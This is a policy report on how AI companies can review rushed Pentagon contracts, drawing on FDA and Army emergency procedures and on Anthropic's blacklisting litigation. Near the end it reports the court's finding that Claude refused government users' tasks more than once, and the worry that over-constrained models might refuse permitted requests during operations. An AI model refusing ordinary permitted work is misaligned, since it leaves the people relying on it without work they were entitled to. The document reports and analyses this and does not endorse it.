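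For the first two tiers, Turner wants the company to be able to suspend service within 72 hours of having good grounds to suspect a violation. He recognises that suspending service during a military operation could endanger people, so in that case he would let the company block particular functions while it investigates. Blocking only some functions also answers part of the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that can shut off its service. A company might secure the right to suspend bulk searches of personal data at a day's notice even if it could never secure the right to shut off everything.

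### How does the company get out?

Only the government can terminate an ordinary federal contract, according to MeriTalk, which cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The government can do so simply because it is in its own interest. *The Government’s Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, calls this power broad but not unlimited. A contractor with a complaint typically has to keep working and seek money later. OpenAI says that it could terminate if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but ordinary federal contracts don't give the company that right.

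OpenAI may still be right about its own deal. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype awards used other transaction agreements, which fall outside the usual rules on disputes, so the parties have whatever rights they negotiated. Tillipman points out that this can also hurt a company, which may have no way out if it forgot to negotiate one. In commercial purchases, by contrast, the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, are normally the starting point, and an agency needs the supplier's consent to widen them.

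Reviewers should first find out what kind of agreement they are reading. They also need to know who decides whether a breach has occurred, how long the other side has to fix it, and whether the company may suspend service in the meantime. An expiry date is a more reliable exit than a right to terminate for breach, because the company doesn't have to prove a breach.

None of this guarantees that the government will let a company withdraw its system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. A handover plan with a fixed period of continued service would give officials less reason to do that. It would also protect soldiers and analysts who depend on the system.

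Another limit of termination is that it comes after the harm. The former CIA lawyer would prefer the company to be able to review each new kind of use and withdraw its product before that use begins. The Pentagon would probably see this as the veto it refused to give Anthropic. A narrower version covering only a few named categories, such as selecting targets, might be easier to obtain.

### How can people without clearances review classified work?

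Most people who understand a model's failures don't have security clearances, and clearances take too long to get after a request arrives. In Turner's framework, two or three of the seven reviewers hold top-secret clearances. They read the classified details and write an unclassified summary, and then all seven decide together. Every reviewer learns at least that the contract exists, which agency wants it, its general category and its stated purpose.

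The summary might explain that the cleared member has read the technical design and thinks it doesn't give operators enough time to judge each target. The other reviewers can question the reasoning but can't check the facts. If the cleared member misunderstood the system, or has worked with the customer for years and come to share its outlook, the other reviewers may never find out.

For this reason, a majority can send a second cleared reader, possibly from outside the company, to write another summary. Two independent accounts that agree are more reassuring than one, and a disagreement shows the others what to question. But to see a particular secret, the reader needs both a clearance and a reason that the government accepts, so the customer can block or delay the second opinion. A company should have the customer approve several readers by name in the contract.

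Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify the summaries because they are the company's own professional judgements. This seems too confident, because under US rules a document that restates or paraphrases classified information is itself classified, whoever writes it. A bare "does not meet our standard" may be safe to share, but the reason for it will sometimes be classified. A cleared employee who guesses wrong about what they can share risks losing their clearance or being prosecuted, so they will tend to write vaguely.

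Turner would give the cleared reader an outside lawyer and wouldn't make them speak if that lawyer found a real legal risk. It would help even more if the company and the customer agreed beforehand on a short unclassified checklist that the reader could fill in, with questions such as whether a person approves each attack, whether the system processes Americans' data in bulk, and whether the company can read the logs. If the government classifies even those answers, the rest of the review body should record that it is relying on one or two people's word. Turner would also refuse any contract whose secrecy prevented the company from monitoring or suspending the system.

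### What do the Pentagon's own tests cover?

Directive 3000.09 gives an executive some reason to assume that the military tests anything dangerous before using it. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. OpenAI's contract repeats the testing requirement.

The directive covers weapons, however, and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need the senior review. A language model that drafts a list of possible targets for an analyst may not count as a weapon system. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still urged the Pentagon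 to update its definitions, because people couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon was. So a company can't treat the directive as proof that somebody will test its model for a particular job.

Testing outside the directive is harder to judge. In 2025, reporters asked whether the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the prototype agreements. An official replied that it would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work, and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, responded in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. He was happy for staff to experiment, but said operational use needs both the companies' test results and the government's own testing.

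The Pentagon also has fewer people to do this. In 2025 it cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half. The office provides independent oversight of whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. That summer Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that the year's defence policy bill, as it then stood, would also roll back requirements to test whether products suit the military's needs. A smaller office could still test a few important systems well. A company signing now should ask whether the office will test its system, and how many people are available to do so.

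Even when the military tests a model, as it did with Claude, the supplier may have no part in it. A model can pass a security test of whether outsiders can break in and still misidentify a building. The company should therefore ask for the test plan and results for the intended use, and how many errors the customer will accept. If the results are secret, a reviewer with security clearance can read them. If nobody has run the test yet, the company can offer its own engineers to help and make approval of that use depend on the outcome.

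## How can an approval be fast without being careless?

An AI company with three days to answer the government can't get every test result and legal opinion it would like. Drug regulators, armies and surgical teams also have to act before they know everything, and outsiders have studied the results. Their experience supports doing most of the work before a request arrives, then approving only part of what the government asks for.

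### Two emergency decisions in 2020

During a declared emergency, the FDA can let doctors use a medical product that hasn't been through normal approval. To grant this "emergency use authorisation", the FDA only needs reasonable grounds to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

On 28 March 2020, a government agency asked the FDA to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and a closely related drug as treatments for Covid, and the FDA agreed the same day. The FDA (2020) later published a memo listing the evidence it had at the time. The drugs worked against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group, and French researchers reported less virus in a survey of 20 patients. The FDA allowed doctors to give the drugs only to hospital patients who had no realistic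 chance of joining a clinical trial.

The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. By then a large randomised trial had found no evidence of benefit, and reports of serious heart problems were coming in. The FDA's pharmacologists had also reread the laboratory studies behind the original decision and concluded that the results had been compared with the wrong measure of how much drug reaches the lungs. On the right measure, the authorised dose was far too weak to stop the virus, and a strong enough dose would have been toxic.

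The pharmacologists submitted that review on 15 May, seven weeks after the FDA authorized the drug. They acknowledged that the drug might still help through its effects on the immune system, so an earlier review wouldn't have settled whether it worked. But the review required no new patients, and a specialist given a few days in March might well have raised the same doubt.

The decision affected more people than the patients who took a useless drug. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *COVID-19 Vaccine and Therapeutic Efforts* that shortages followed, which affected people who took the drug for its approved uses. GAO also found that the FDA cited no clinical trial data and published no memo explaining its reasoning until it revoked the authorisation. Three law professors argue that the agency cut corners in response to White House pressure, according to The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Corners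 on COVID-19 Treatments?* (2023). In the FDA's defence, many doctors were already prescribing the drug, and its side effects were familiar from decades of other use.

On 6 October 2020, before any company had asked for authorisation of a Covid vaccine, the FDA published what it would want to see. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for at least one well-designed late-stage trial, a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, and a plan to keep monitoring vaccinated people. Companies were to send manufacturing data a month before applying. An outside committee would discuss each vaccine in a public meeting, and the public would get the briefing papers at least two business days before the meeting.

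These criteria already accepted less safety data for the sake of speed. An FDA official told GAO that companies seeking a full licence usually submit six months of it. The agency settled for two months, but it did so before it knew which company would benefit.

The criteria also made it unlikely that any vaccine would be authorized before the presidential election that November, as GBH's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) noted. News outlets reported that the White House had blocked the criteria, but two administration officials denied this. The FDA then disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for the committee and issued the full guidance hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Publishing the criteria meant that nobody could relax them for one applicant without it being noticed.

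The extra steps didn't take long. Pfizer planned to apply in late November 2020, and the FDA had authorised two vaccines by 8 January 2021, according to GAO. Healthcare Purchasing News' *GAO makes recommendations on the federal public health response to COVID-19* reports that the FDA also released detailed decision memos for both.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people who decided in March. They faced a new disease with no treatment, while the vaccine reviewers had months to prepare and results from large trials. Vaccines also go to healthy people, which justifies a higher standard. And the vaccines worked, which no procedure could have guaranteed. But hydroxychloroquine was not the only hurried request from within government that turned out badly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Wastes No Time In COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Reviews* reports that government bodies got two of the three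 fastest reviews of Covid treatments and vaccines, and that the FDA later revoked or limited both authorisations.

For an AI company, the most useful part of the vaccine process is probably the published criteria. A company could tell the Pentagon today what evidence it would need before supporting, say, intelligence analysis on a classified network, so that officials could start collecting it before they were in a hurry. Thomson and Nachlis (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorizations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, drew similar lessons from hydroxychloroquine and recommended advisory committees and requirements to follow up after an authorisation.

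### How the US Army releases equipment early

The US Army's materiel release process checks that equipment is safe, does its job and comes with enough support before soldiers use it. *AR 700–142* (2013), a regulation the Army has since replaced, set out how to give soldiers equipment they needed before those checks were finished.

An urgent release was only for troops who were deployed or about to deploy. It covered a specific quantity, location and use. The manager responsible for the equipment had to disclose every known hazard and limitation, and a general or a civilian of equal rank had to sign to accept them on behalf of the unit. Safety staff reviewed the risks again at least once a year, and after an accident or a change in the equipment or its mission. The equipment needed a new release if it changed or if its known hazards were affected.

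To prevent abuse, the Army also barred managers from using an urgent release to catch up on a late schedule, spend a budget before its deadline or get around the normal rules.

For equipment that was less urgent but still not ready, the Army had a conditional release, which came with a "get-well plan". For each problem, the plan listed a temporary workaround, a deadline for the fix and whether the fix was funded. Managers had three years to complete the plan. If it failed, a loophole let them convert the temporary release to a full one without fixing the remaining problem, provided that the equipment met safety requirements and the releasing authority judged the problem acceptable.

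For some software, the Army aimed to move faster still, answering an urgent request from a unit within 72 hours. It then had 12 months to produce a fully tested version. Hegseth also gave Anthropic three days, but the Army's short route was for smaller changes. If the request concerned a safety problem or a function essential to the mission, the software had to meet the stricter requirements for an urgent materiel release.

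In July 2026, after a six-month pilot involving 26 programmes, the Army announced a new policy to replace a process it now thinks was too slow. Managers choose the checks that matter for their equipment instead of working through a fixed list, and they agree early with safety and testing staff on what evidence will be needed. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) reports that one drone programme delivered more than eight months sooner.

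McCallum leads the Army's work on materiel release, so he isn't a neutral judge of the pilot, and his article reports time saved but no accident figures. The early agreements seem worth copying, but a company should be more careful about the part of the reform that lets the executives responsible for delivering equipment also approve its release. McCallum argues that the person accountable for the result should make the decision, but the equivalent in an AI company would be letting the head of government sales approve those sales.

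### Do checklists help?

A checklist seems useful for a company in a hurry, and there is good evidence for the kind used in operating-room emergencies. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through a total of 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly assigned half of its emergencies and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6 percent of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one, and every team did better with the checklists.

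The trial used simulated patients, so it can't show how many lives the lists would save. But the effect was large, and other studies have found similar ones. In a simulated surgical ward, for example, a written aid cut missed steps from 33 to 10 percent, according to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*.

The evidence on routine surgery is more mixed. An international study in 2009 found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither drop was statistically significant.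 The data are compatible with a modest benefit, but probably not with the near-halving of deaths found in the earlier study.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98 percent of operations, but the province hadn't required any formal team training. In an editorial on the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that the reported compliance was real, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) discusses his doubts. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list for only 39 percent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose list was fully completed, although staff may have found it easier to complete for patients who were less ill.

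The other explanation is that the checklist was never as good as the early studies suggested. Teams may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

A first classified contract is more like the simulated emergencies than routine surgery, because it is rare, stressful and easy to get wrong by forgetting something. A short checklist would help a tired lawyer remember to ask for the partner's contract, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether a model is reliable enough to suggest targets. If a company reports its compliance rate to the board, that rate will probably be about as high as Ontario's 98 percent, whether or not staff are using the checklist properly.

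### What to prepare before any request

The procedure below is original to this report. Its parts come from the evidence above and from the failures at AI companies, but nobody has tested them together, and the time limits are guesses that a company should adjust.

The company starts by writing down its red lines in language it could put straight into a contract, along with a few borderline cases it has already decided. For example, if it won't support mass surveillance, it decides whether an agency may use the model to search a database of a million people for one named suspect. People will give a more considered answer to that question when they aren't facing an ultimatum.

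Written limits go out of date as models improve, and officials can learn to describe a request so that the limits don't quite cover it. The company should review the limits with every major model, and let reviewers object to a deal that follows their wording but defeats their purpose.

It then sorts possible deployments into classes, so that nobody wastes a day reviewing a spelling checker.

| Class | Examples | Fastest approval |
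|---|---|---|
| Routine | Drafting letters, summarising purchasing rules | Same day, by one reviewer, on standard terms |
| Serious | Analysing intelligence about named suspects, defending networks | Three days, for limited uses and a limited period |
| Critical | Suggesting targets, searching bulk personal data, breaking into networks | Only after tests of the model on that use |

Sales staff will want to call every deployment routine, so someone outside the deal has to classify each one, and doubtful cases should go into the stricter class. An air-gapped deployment of a general-purpose model counts as critical whatever the customer says it is for, because the company won't be able to see whether the use changes.

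The company also needs a group of reviewers on call, with the same mix of skills and clearances as a decision red team, plus a security engineer. Each member needs a deputy. They must be free to drop other work, which is expensive, so executives will be tempted to cut the rota after a quiet year. The same people shouldn't handle every emergency, or they will end up as worn out as the Starliner team.

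Finally, for each important contract term, such as the right to suspend service, lawyers prepare the version the company wants and the weakest version it would accept. Only two or three people should have the weakest version, because a customer that learns it has no reason to offer anything better. The company can still publish its red lines and the evidence it requires.

### When the request arrives

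Every request goes first to an intake officer who doesn't work in sales. That includes amendments and requests that come through partners. The officer records when the complete draft arrived, chooses the class and calls the reviewers.

The officer also asks the customer for a short statement signed by a senior official. The official should state which unit needs the model, what the unit will do with it, and what would go wrong if the answer took two more weeks. The last part may be hard to write for an official who mainly wants to spend a budget or make an announcement. The Army asked its own commanders for much the same information.

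This won't catch all false urgency, since officials can exaggerate. It can also be unfair to a unit whose real reason is secret. In that case, a reviewer with the right clearance can hear the reason and tell the others only whether it seems convincing.

A decision red team then spends one day writing its opposing brief while engineers run tests and lawyers check the draft against the red lines. The brief would be very embarrassing if it leaked, because it contains the best arguments against the deal in the words of the company's own staff. Executives may therefore ask to hear it orally, but they should still get it in writing, because nobody can later check whether they answered an objection that was never written down. The company can better protect the brief by numbering the copies and limiting who reads it, as long as it doesn't treat an authorised complaint to the board as a leak.

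The decision-maker signs a decision record before signing the contract. One or two pages are enough for the decision, the evidence for it, what remains unknown and an answer to each objection. Before GAO released its report, the FDA promised to publish its scientific reviews for all emergency authorisations of drugs and vaccines, according to FDAnews' *GAO Critiques Transparency of FDA's Emergency Use Authorizations*. A company can't publish details of classified work, but it can usually tell its staff that a record exists and who signed it.

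Records can become a formality, as the checklists in Ontario did. An auditor should pick a few each year and check the evidence behind them, rather than count how many are complete. If a record lists an engineer's test of the suspension switch, there should be a log of that test.

Nobody may sign until the company has evidence of who will use the system, what they will use it for, what the company can see and stop, and how the arrangement ends. Nobody can override this rule. If evidence on any of these points is missing, executives can cut the part of the deal that depends on it and sign the rest. If reviewers run out of time, their silence doesn't count as approval.

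A determined chief executive could ignore even this. To make that harder, the directors can adopt the rule themselves and allow changes to it only when no deal is pending. The lawyer who prepares the final contract would release it for signature only with a complete record attached. The company will sometimes lose a good contract under this rule because the customer had honest reasons for not answering. That is the main reason to apply the rule to four questions rather than all eight.

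### After the company says yes

Under a deadline, the company should give only conditional approval, which covers specific uses and expires after a set period unless someone renews it. Ninety days seems reasonable for a first deployment. The approval record should list each unfinished check, who is responsible for it, and when it is due, much like the Army's get-well plan.

The expiry date has to be in the contract. An internal memo that expires after 90 days doesn't entitle the company to stop supplying anything.

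Expiry creates another deadline, and tired reviewers may approve the renewal without checking it properly. They should therefore start a month early. The customer also needs to know what happens if the review runs late, so the contract can provide for a short handover during which existing work continues but no new users or uses are added. To avoid the Army's loophole, the company should allow only one renewal with the same check unfinished. If the check still isn't done when that renewal expires, the customer should lose the use it covers.

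A change of model, user or use needs a new review before it takes effect. The review can be short if little has changed. New models come out so often that small updates could overwhelm reviewers, so for these the company might rerun a standard set of tests and involve people only if the results change by more than an agreed amount. A new user or use always needs human review.

The company should announce the deal only once the terms are final and someone has checked the announcement against the signed text. This would have spared OpenAI at least some of its trouble in March. The customer may announce first, as the Pentagon has done, so the company should have a two-sentence statement ready saying that talks continue and it has not yet agreed. Waiting also creates a risk that staff will hear about the deal from a reporter. Executives can brief them as soon as the contract is signed, an hour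 or two before the public announcement.

### A three-day ultimatum, hour by hour

Imagine a company whose model already summarises reports for a defence ministry, on servers the company runs. At 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, the ministry demands a new contract by 5 p.m. on Friday. It wants the model on a classified network for "all lawful purposes". Officials mention translation, analysis of terrorist suspects, searches of commercial location data and help choosing targets.

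The company can run approval steps in parallel where possible instead of one after another. *DoDD 5000.71* (2012), the Department of Defense's directive on urgent needs, tells officials to do this.

| Hours elapsed | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Tuesday, 5–8 p.m. | Intake officer gets the full draft, asks for the statement of need and calls the reviewers. Eligible staff privately write down whether they would sign. |
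| 3–15 | Overnight | One lawyer compares the draft with the red lines. Everyone else sleeps. |
| 15–27 | Wednesday, 8 a.m.–8 p.m. | Red team writes its brief. Engineers test the network connection and run prepared sample tasks. Deal team puts the four key questions to the ministry. |
| 27–39 | Overnight | Automated tests continue. |
| 39–45 | Thursday, 8 a.m.–2 p.m. | Chief executive reads the brief, questions its authors and decides what to accept, narrow or refuse. The head of the board's risk committee gets a summary. |
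| 45–51 | Thursday, 2–8 p.m. | Company sends a counter-offer using its prepared text. |
| 51–63 | Overnight | Ministry's lawyers consider it. |
| 63–69 | Friday, 8 a.m.–2 p.m. | The two sides negotiate. Reviewers read every change. |
| 69–71 | Friday, 2–4 p.m. | A lawyer checks the final file. Chief executive completes the decision record, then signs or declines. |
| 71–72 | Friday, 4–5 p.m. | Spare hour for a late change, which reviewers must see. |

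By Thursday afternoon the company can probably approve translation, because it has run the sample tasks, knows which units will have accounts and has confirmed that its cleared staff can read the logs.

The company can offer a narrower version of the work on suspects. Analysts in two named units could use the model on people already under investigation, and would check each summary against the original documents. The approval would last 90 days. If the ministry can't say which units need the model for this work, the company leaves the work out of the approval.

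The company has to refuse the other uses. Three days isn't enough to test whether the model confuses a clinic with a barracks, so help with targets must wait. Searching location data for patterns among millions of people would cross the company's red line, and more testing wouldn't change that. The company also has to remove the phrase "all lawful purposes", because it would permit the refused uses. When it refuses to help with targets, it can offer a test plan and a date, such as joint trials starting in two weeks.

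If the ministry insists on everything or nothing, the company declines and keeps its offer open in writing. The three days of work still leave it with a tested translation service, a list of the exact points in dispute and an offer that more reasonable officials can accept later.

A serious objection is that delay can also get people killed. If troops are already under fire and the model would help them find the people shooting at them, a company that asks for two weeks of tests may be responsible for deaths it never hears about. The Pentagon's directive accepts "reasonable risk" in urgent cases for this reason, and officers know far more than a software company about the harm delay can do.

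The procedure gives only a partial answer. The company could let those troops use the model for translation or searching maintenance manuals the same day. For targeting, it could send engineers to test the model alongside the unit's existing methods, with nobody acting on the model's output until it has done well enough. That is still slower than giving the unit the model immediately, but an unreliable model could also direct fire onto the wrong building, and urgency doesn't make it more accurate. If the company thinks it may one day want to help in such a case, it should start those tests now.

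### When is delay worth it?

Once the red lines and the four key questions are settled, a company may still wonder whether to take a few more days. A simple test is to compare what the extra review would save, on average, with what it would cost. Delay pays when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the deal has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the extra review finds the flaw and the company acts on it, *h* is the harm that acting on it would prevent, and *c* is the loss the delay would cause. Both *h* and *c* should include effects on everyone, not just the company.

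Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw that would do $50 million of harm. Three more days of review would have a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The extra review is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $2 million. If the delay costs $600,000, the company should wait.

That assumes the company can't stop the harm after signing. On a hosted system, the company might notice the problem and suspend the service before most of the damage occurs. If it could prevent 90 percent of the harm that way, a review before signing would prevent only the remaining $5 million in harm.

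| Deployment | Harm avoided by finding the flaw first | Value of three more days | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped, no way to intervene | $50 million | $2 million | $600,000 | Wait |
| Hosted, 90 percent of harm preventable | $5 million | $200,000 | $600,000 | Sign |
| Air-gapped, troops urgently need it | $50 million | $2 million | $5 million | Sign |

All these numbers are invented. With the first row's figures, signing becomes better than waiting once the company can prevent more than 70 percent of the harm after deployment starts. So a company can sometimes save more time by negotiating a working suspension switch than by hurrying its reviewers. But it shouldn't assume the switch will stay useful, because after a year the customer may depend on the model so heavily that suspending it would also do serious harm.

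The same calculation can help a company decide when to stop reviewing. Suppose the first extra day of review has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 2. In the air-gapped case, those days are worth $1.5 million, $400,000 and $100,000. If each day costs $200,000, the company should review for two more days and then decide.

Anyone can get the answer they want from this calculation by changing a number. An executive who wants to sign can put the chance of a flaw at 1 percent, and a reviewer who opposes the deal can put the harm at a billion dollars. The deal team and the red team should therefore write down their estimates separately. If they disagree mainly about how likely the model is to fail, a test might settle it, but more testing won't help if they disagree about how bad a wrongful arrest is.

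The sum also leaves out false alarms. Reviewers sometimes see a flaw where there is none and block a good deal. A company that knows this happens should add the expected loss from blocking good deals to the cost of delay.

Companies should keep red lines out of this calculation. A company that rules out mass surveillance on principle has ruled it out even when refusing would have serious consequences.

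Threats are harder to deal with. If the government threatens to punish the company for missing the deadline, the punishment counts as a harm of delay, and it could easily be larger than every other number in the table. The flaw is as likely and as harmful as before, but the calculation now favours signing. A government that understands this can get a quick signature by making the threat big enough.

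## What if the government punishes a refusal?

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened either to bar Anthropic as a security risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential to national defence. He chose to bar the company, and the months that followed are the best evidence available of how refusing the US government can harm an AI company.

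### From ultimatum to blacklist

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. State Department officials gave instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Treasury and other agencies also dropped Claude.

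The paperwork came afterwards, starting on 3 March, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one from 2010 and the other from 2018. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the other measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. Its judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation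 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Claude | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to stop doing business with Anthropic | All military contractors | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | National security systems and their suppliers | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
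| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

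### What did the refusal cost Anthropic?

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a project for the FDA.

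Anthropic also says the designation has cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and it has a stake in the case. The government didn't rebut the forecast but cited April and June reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had already limited the damage.

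Her reasoning is fair, but Anthropic grew even though the 2018 designation remained in force throughout, so the company could survive losing its Pentagon work. Whether it could have survived the wider boycott as comfortably is much less clear, because Lin suspended the boycott after 27 days.

The Pentagon's business did go to competitors. By September all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved, and Michael told reporters that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, as Vincent reported. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacement. Anthropic could also still lose business from contractors. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

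Hostility toward Anthropic varied across the government. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the company's Mythos model. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

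### Why did two courts disagree?

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law didn't apply, because it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

The government's handling of the designation weakened its case. The entire rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also the negotiator. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the department's intelligence chief. Nobody recorded any discussion of milder measures. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and warned about future versions of the model instead.

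Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. They noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

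Part of the difference comes from the laws, since the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and doesn't require an adversary. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words show that it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what else could count as a risk. Unless the full court changes the ruling, a company that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential has to assume that the Pentagon can exclude the company from its supply chain.

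### The government's case

Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company if its restrictions get soldiers killed. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Amodei doesn't claim a say in military decisions, so the dispute is about whether limiting a product amounts to having a say in them.

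Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. This could happen without anyone at the company intending harm. For example, a model might refuse an analyst's request that Anthropic meant to allow because the request resembled one it was meant to refuse.

Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If his account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because commanders under attack can't wait for an executive to answer a call.

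The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to important technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) similarly argues that once a military has built its work around one model, the mere possibility that the supplier will withdraw it gives the supplier bargaining power. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude fits its argument well.

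The government can also point out that its staff must already obey the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war. A supplier's policy adds a second set of rules, which the supplier writes and interprets without a legislature or a court. Officials may not know how the supplier will read a phrase like "mass surveillance" until they need an answer.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier, and nobody in Lin's court disputed its right to do so. They also give it some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' products, although Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules can also restrict subcontractors. They don't justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

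### The replies

Private companies can usually decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Declining is easiest to defend before deployment. Once soldiers depend on a model, a company that refuses new terms may be taking away something they need. In this case, though, the Pentagon asked for the new terms. It had used Claude under the same two restrictions for two years, praised the model and given Anthropic a security clearance.

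The law may also be out of date, as Amodei argued about the government's purchases of personal data. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) calls both of Anthropic's restrictions essential because legal oversight of such uses is so weak. Officials can reply that Congress should fix the law and that a company has no mandate to do it. That reply is strong against a company that tries to control what the government does with other tools, but weaker against one that only limits its own product, since officials can still use someone else's product for anything the law allows.

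Democratic control also involves Congress, not just the president and his secretary of war. More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders, including Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, asked Congress to examine the threat against Anthropic. They objected that the government was using a power meant for foreign infiltrators against an American company.

Some limits concern whether the product works, a technical question that an election can't settle. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail. Even the surveillance restriction was partly technical, because the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, and said that the best current systems can't reliably handle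 fully autonomous lethal targeting. They had no commercial reason to help a competitor, though they may share its outlook.

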